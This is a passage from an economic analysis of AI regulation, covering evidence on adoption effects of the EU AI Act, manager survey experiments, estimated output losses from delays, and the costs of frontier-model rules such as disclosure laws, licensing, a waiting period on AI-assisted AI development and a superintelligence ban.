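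Such surveys may also miss AI that staff use without telling anyone. *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), from the German economic research institute ZEW, points out that employees can usually start using AI tools on their own, whereas earlier digital technologies often needed a large investment by the firm. A rule that makes managers cautious may therefore reduce official adoption more than actual use.

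### Did the AI Act cut French adoption by 35 points?

*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis from Central European University, makes the most dramatic claim about adoption. It uses difference-in-differences to compare France, which is subject to the AI Act, with the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent law, and concludes that AI adoption is 35 percentage points lower where a policy exists. The result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.089).

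An effect this large is hard to believe. The thesis quotes an official British adoption rate of 15%, and if French adoption would otherwise have been near that, a fall of 35 percentage points would take it below zero.

The model's adoption figures come from a dataset that a data analyst compiled and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. In that dataset, British adoption fell sharply after the Act arrived and French adoption rose, so a simple comparison suggested that the law helped. The estimate turned negative only after Ion added controls for each country's governance, innovation capacity and digital capacity. The model then had seven coefficients, but its explanatory variables differ only by country and year. Two countries over five years give at most ten distinct combinations, so small changes to the model could easily reverse the result. The governance score also partly measures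 how well a country regulates AI, so controlling for it may remove some of the effect the thesis is looking for.

Better data wouldn't solve the problem of having only one pair of countries. France and Britain both held national elections in the summer of 2024, and the method would attribute any effect of those elections on business to the AI Act. Britain also has some AI rules, since its government told existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, with a light touch (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

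The thesis also covers only one year after the law, 2024, which is too short. The Act entered into force that August, and none of its duties applied until 2025. Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act* reports that in a survey of 602 German companies soon after the Act entered into force, 24% had never heard of it and only 3% had studied it in depth. Ion acknowledges that the period is short and urges caution. The thesis provides no usable estimate of the Act's effect.

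### What managers plan to do when they read about rules

Experiments avoid the need to find a comparable country. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. Each read a randomly chosen short text and then said in how many business processes they would use AI the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

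Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act planned about 16% fewer uses of AI than those who read nothing about regulation. The Act is a proposed federal law that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what harm they might do. Texts about rules for the manager's own industry had no significant effect. But one of them described a road safety regulator that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars, so the average effect of these texts mixes responses to stricter and looser regulation.

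A fourth text only reminded managers that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights covered AI. It cut their plans at least as much as the text about the new law did. Some of the 16% may therefore come from thinking about lawsuits, which managers would face even without an AI law.

The managers didn't cut their AI budgets, but they moved about three percentage points of spending from training staff and buying software to planning how to use AI. They also gave more weight to safety. The fall in planned uses was clearest among firms with revenue below $10 million, as expected from the fixed-cost argument.

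Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that its experiment measured intentions. Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, and nobody checked what their firms did afterwards. Two German experiments give some idea of whether intentions lead to action, although they gave people information about automation or the benefits of AI, not about rules. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation made tax advisers 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI, but didn't change how many vacancies they posted. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff told firms about AI's productivity gains and followed them for a year. Adoption rose where the respondent had the authority to decide. A manager's view of AI can therefore change what a firm does, so the Brookings result is worth taking seriously, but nobody has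 done a similar follow-up after giving managers information about regulation.

### From slower adoption to lost output

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to raise European productivity by about 1% in total over five years (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*). They calculate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce this gain by over 30%, leaving productivity about 0.3% lower. That calculation uses a scenario in which the rules halve the AI exposure of the work they affect, a figure the economists assumed rather than measured. *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article for the fund, argues that Europe's gains also depend on a more integrated single market.

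A simpler calculation makes it easier to see what such results depend on. As a share of one year's output, the loss from a delay is roughly:

delay in years × share of work affected × productivity gain in that work

Suppose a rule delays AI by six months. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an estimate that language models could greatly speed up about 15% of the tasks American workers do. If a fifth of firms use AI, as in the EU, and they do a fifth of the work, then AI speeds up 15% × 20% = 3% of all work. For the gain, take the 14% that Bentata and Bouzou quote for low-skilled support workers:

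0.5 × 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0021

The delay costs 0.21% of one year's output, or €2.1 billion in an economy that produces €1 trillion a year. Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the loss, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of plausible values. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Low value | Loss | High value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 month | 0.035% | 18 months | 0.63% |
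| Share of work affected | 0.3% | 0.021% | 15% | 1.05% |
| Productivity gain | 6.4% | 0.096% | 26% | 0.39% |

The delays are roughly as long as the Italian ban and the wait for Meta's assistant. The low share is for a rule that affects a tenth of AI use, and the high share is for one that affects every suitable task in an economy where all firms have adopted AI. The gains are the Italian programmers' 6.4% and the 26% increase in tasks completed by programmers using a coding assistant in a field experiment cited by Bonabi and colleagues.

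The loss depends most on the share of work affected. Moving from the low to the high value for that share makes the loss 50 times as large, compared with 18 times for the delay and 4 times for the gain. A rule on hiring software affects a small part of the economy's work, so even a long delay causes little loss, but a rule that holds back a general-purpose model could affect nearly everyone who uses AI.

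But people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would raise the gain from 14% to 16%, a six-month delay reduces a year's output by 0.03% instead of 0.21%. On the other hand, most of these inputs describe tools from 2023 to 2025. Later models can do more, so both the share of work and the gain are probably higher now.

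A rule that permanently puts firms off AI can eventually reduce output more than a temporary delay, because the loss recurs every year. If the 16% fall in American managers' plans turned into a lasting fall in use, the loss would be about 0.07% of output a year, assuming the same 3% of work and 14% gain. After a little over three years, it would exceed the total loss from the six-month delay.

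## What rules for the most advanced models cost

The rules that safety researchers favour for general-purpose models differ enormously in cost. Publishing safety plans probably costs a leading developer less than 1% of its spending, while a ban on superintelligence would forgo whatever value the technology would have created.

For now, anyone who wants to know what a frontier-model law costs the developers it covers has to estimate it from what each rule requires. The studies of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act don't measure this, and the American laws are still too new for a good study.

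| Rule | Who it covers | What developers must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | California and New York: models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue. EU: general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable | Publish or file risk documents; report serious incidents | Staff time |
| Outside testing | Companies at or near the frontier | Let government or licensed testers examine their models | Staff time, fees and some delay |
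| Licensing | Companies at or near the frontier | Get approval before release, and perhaps before training | Delay and the risk of refusal |
| A wait between models | Companies at or near the frontier | Keep a much stronger model away from work on its successors for a time | Slower progress |
| A ban on superintelligence | Potentially every developer | Stop short of a set level of capability | The benefits of models that nobody builds |

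### Safety plans and incident reports

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines, according to the National Law Review, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Few models are large enough for the law to apply. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will be above the threshold by 2026 and that the number will grow rapidly after that.

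A large developer has to write, follow and publish a framework for managing these risks, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). It also has to publish reports that describe its models' intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers comply if they already disclose the information for these reports in a model card. Companies often publish this document alongside a new model, so much of the work was already part of a normal launch.

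SB 53 costs companies little to comply with, partly because nobody routinely checks the documents it requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

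The EU's rules are stricter than California's, and the heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death that a model caused, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, far more than California can fine it for a violation.

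Unclear wording adds to the cost. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain because it depends on one definition. This may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. TechRepublic reports that Meta refused to sign the code, and quotes a commentator saying that start-ups struggle most with the documentation because they have no in-house lawyers.

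Cost estimates are scarce. The EU code gives no figure and says only that managing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources." In the nearest official estimate, from 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost at about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, but for a high-risk system such as hiring software, which needs different documents from a frontier model. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with certain rules, including a federal reporting rule.

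### A reporting law's cost for large and small developers

If a leading developer assigned 20 people full time to complying with a reporting law, they would cost about $26 million a year at Anthropic's average staff cost of $107,000 per worker per month. That is about 0.4% of the $6.8 billion a year that Anthropic's whole staff costs at the same rate. The share of total spending would be smaller, because Anthropic also pays for a lot of computing. If computing cost twice as much as staff, compliance would make up about 0.13% of the two combined.

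Anthropic is already voluntarily spending more on safety than the reporting law is assumed to cost. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 people, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards. At Anthropic's average staff cost, 100 people cost about $128 million a year, five times the assumed cost of the law.

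If legislators lowered the threshold to cover a developer that spends $10 million a year, complying would cost that developer less than $26 million because it would have fewer models and simpler documents. Based on the German figures, it would spend 6% of its budget in the first year and 1% in later years. The table also includes a developer with a budget of $500 million, about the size at which the heavier duties in California and New York begin.

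| Yearly cost of the law | Leading developer, $6.8 billion in staff costs | Mid-sized developer, $500 million budget | Small developer, $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.0015% | 0.02% | 1% |
| $600,000 | 0.009% | 0.12% | 6% |
| $26 million | 0.4% | 5% | 260% |

A reporting law with no size threshold would therefore favour large firms, as Sacks says, but the Californian and New York laws mostly don't. A small developer pays nothing under them unless it trains a frontier model, and most small developers can't afford the computing for that. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier draft of the bill, put the cost of a training run large enough to cross the threshold in the "high tens of millions of dollars". If a run costs $80 million, spending $600,000 on reporting adds less than 1% to the cost of entering the market.

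The entrenchment argument is stronger for mid-sized developers. Employing 20 reporting staff would take a far larger share of a $500 million budget than of Anthropic's, although a developer of that size might need fewer.

The 10^26 threshold could also become a problem for smaller firms, because more of them will be able to afford a training run of that size as computing gets cheaper. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, so legislators will have regular chances to raise the threshold, but they may also feel pressure to lower it. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and customise, leaving few guardrails. If a legislature responded by applying the frontier rules to small models, it would create the barrier that Sacks describes.

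### Outside testing and licensing

Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

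Amodei's November plan, which Parekh (2026) summarises in the newsletter post *AI*, goes further. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model, began to use one internally, or released one. The government or licensed companies would test the models. Outside evaluators would also work inside each developer with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do at banks.

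Testing need not be very expensive. Britain spends around $80 million a year on its whole AI Security Institute, which is about 1% of Anthropic's yearly staff costs. Delay could cost more. Under Amodei's plan, testers could block a release or stop a company from training a model, so the test would in effect be a licence. Amodei says the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one of them could lose its place in the market after a delay as long as the ten months that medical device companies reported.

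How long approval takes will depend partly on whether regulators know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal regime. It finds that OpenAI described how federal law would override state laws in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors. Most of what the regime needs to work doesn't exist yet, and until it does, developers can't know in advance what will pass.

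OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made another proposal on 30 November. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the labs would agree on limits to AI's intelligence relative to humans, and would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each one. This would not affect most smaller developers, but it needs a reliable measure of intelligence even more than ordinary licensing does.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

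The newest idea in Amodei's plan is a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes this limit among five principles for a federal law. A passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company builds a model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

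The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps design a more powerful one. The wait alone would not stop a company from selling the model, though the tests in the same plan might.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which doesn't apply to work on safety and security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

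A 60-day wait need not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers can go on using the old models in the meantime. If *w* is the length of the wait and *s* is how many times faster research would go with the new model, then:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days. If researchers can get almost nothing done without it, they lose nearly the full 60. The total also depends on how often such models appear:

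| | One such model a year | One every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Waits during what would have been a year of progress | 1 | 3 |
| Total delay if each model doubles research speed | 30 to 45 days | 90 to 135 days |
| Maximum delay | 60 to 90 days | 180 to 270 days |

If one such model came out each year, the wait would stretch a year of progress to at most about 15 months. If one came out every four months, a year of progress could take as long as 21 months. The wait therefore slows fast progress much more than slow progress, as a limit on self-improvement should. If models could build their own successors in a week, a 60-day wait would make each generation take almost ten times as long.

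Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only 84 days over six generations, even if all progress stopped during the waits. By the same method, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about a year to a year and a half. Häggström also argues that Anthropic should adopt the longer wait even if its competitors don't.

When a model is delayed, the people who would have used it lose some output. In the earlier example, getting a modestly better model six months late cost 0.03% of a year's output. A delay of 60 to 90 days would cost 0.010% to 0.015%, or about $3 billion to $4.4 billion in an economy of $30 trillion. The cost would rise if the next model were a larger improvement or businesses used AI for more of their work.

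Delaying a model could also lead to more deaths. Amodei began as a biologist and took up AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. If a future model helped find a treatment that saved 100,000 people a year, a delay of 60 to 90 days would mean 16,000 to 25,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether the next model would help find such a treatment, but a full account of the rules' effects has to include the possibility.

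American developers could also lose some of their lead over Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. One wait a year would use up two or three months of it at most, but three could use up six to nine. This assumes that Chinese developers don't wait and don't rely on American advances. Amodei wants tighter export controls to keep them from catching up.

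### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying it has fixed costs that "big labs can absorb", particularly when they sell a single family of models. He argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would exclude most of those custom models. Unlike paperwork, the wait applies to whichever company has just built a much stronger model and gives competitors time to catch up. If Anthropic were two months ahead, a 60-day wait could erase its lead.

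The plan might still protect the leading companies as a group. A new competitor that reached the frontier would have to accept auditors, resident evaluators and delays while trying to overtake companies that grew without them. This is a better argument for Sacks's position than the one about custom models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related concern about Amodei's first essay, published in September. Karpf favours regulation but questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

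*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced the delay. Investors may have expected new rules to protect the company. But its shares had fallen below their listing price the week before, and the announcement included several other changes, so a one-day rise is weak evidence about the plan.

Amodei's other requests are more informative. Under the bootleggers and Baptists model, a self-interested company would probably want one weak federal law to replace state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complied. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. He wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules, and says compliance should not shield companies from liability. Either position could cost Anthropic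 a lot of money. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

### A ban, and the economics of slowing down

The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new federal agency ban superintelligence. ethanelasky mentions similar proposals from outside Congress: a draft by the campaign group ControlAI and a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the world would lose its benefits.

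Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers a way to think about this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI increases people's consumption by a share *g* every year but also brings a yearly chance *δ* of human extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI progress is worth the risk as long as:

g > δ × v

With growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and a *v* of 6, the expected loss is 6%, which is less than the gain from growth, so society should carry on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

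How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be about 55 times richer and would have run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as in another of Jones's cases, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The right policy therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists still dispute, as well as on the size of the risk.

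In the model, with the same growth and *v*, a permanent ban would make sense immediately only if the yearly risk were above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

A temporary wait needs a slightly different calculation. If AI adds *g* to yearly growth and a wait delays this by *w* years, consumption is lower afterwards by roughly *g* × *w*. The wait is worth that loss if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

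g × w ÷ v

If AI adds eight percentage points to growth, the wait delays progress by 90 days (about a quarter of a year), and *v* is still 6, the result is 0.08 × 0.25 ÷ 6, or about 0.33%. The wait would then have to prevent extinction in at least one case in 300. If AI added only one point to growth, one case in 2,400 would be enough. Both figures assume that the world never makes up the lost time and count only people alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept the wait for a smaller reduction in risk.

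Nobody can measure how much a wait would reduce the risk, so people could all accept the formula and still disagree completely about the policy. Trump would presumably see no benefit in waiting, and people who make the China argument might think a wait increases the risk. Häggström thinks the current course will probably end in disaster, so he would consider 90 days far too short.

Waiting is more valuable if people learn something in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that may turn out to be dangerous and that industries can't easily abandon after adopting it. In their model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then speed up if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Without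 regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

The economist Joshua Gans has challenged the case for delay by pointing out that people may learn about a technology's harms only by using it. If so, a delay would postpone that learning, and faster adoption could be better, especially if people can reverse it. Amodei's wait partly avoids this problem because, unlike an outright ban, it would let customers use the new model and find its faults before it helped to build the next one.

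### Rules along the AI supply chain

Two recent theoretical papers examine how policy affects large developers and the businesses that build on their models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) considers a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide whether to do more safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

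The developer may spend too little on safety because it doesn't get the full benefit. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save ten agencies $2 million each in accidents and lost reputation. If the developer can recover only 40% of those savings through higher fees, it gets back $8 million, so it doesn't pay for the training, even though the developer and agencies together would have gained $10 million. The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others.

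In this model, a legal minimum level of safety raises spending on safety, whether it applies to the developer or to the agencies. But a very strict minimum reduces profits, which could slow adoption or lead the developer to leave the market and withdraw its AI model.

Tsoy considers everyday failures such as offensive answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. But the argument probably applies even more strongly to catastrophes, since most of the victims would be neither the developer nor its customers. The results also depend on how economists model the market. In an earlier paper that modeled one developer and one business customer, Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules could make AI less safe. Tsoy's model, which represents safety costs, competition and bargaining differently, doesn't produce that effect.

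Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study which policies help consumers when two firms adapt the same developer's model for their own products, such as legal assistants. Policies that make the firms compete harder on price help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. When these are cheap, lower prices leave the firms with too little reason to improve their products, and quality suffers. Computing subsidies, by contrast, help consumers only when these costs are low.

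In this model, policies that increase competition on quality, such as stopping firms from exaggerating what their products can do, always help consumers. They also raise the developer's profits and lower those of the two firms. A rule can therefore strengthen a large AI developer without imposing a fixed cost on its smaller customers, and still leave the public better off.
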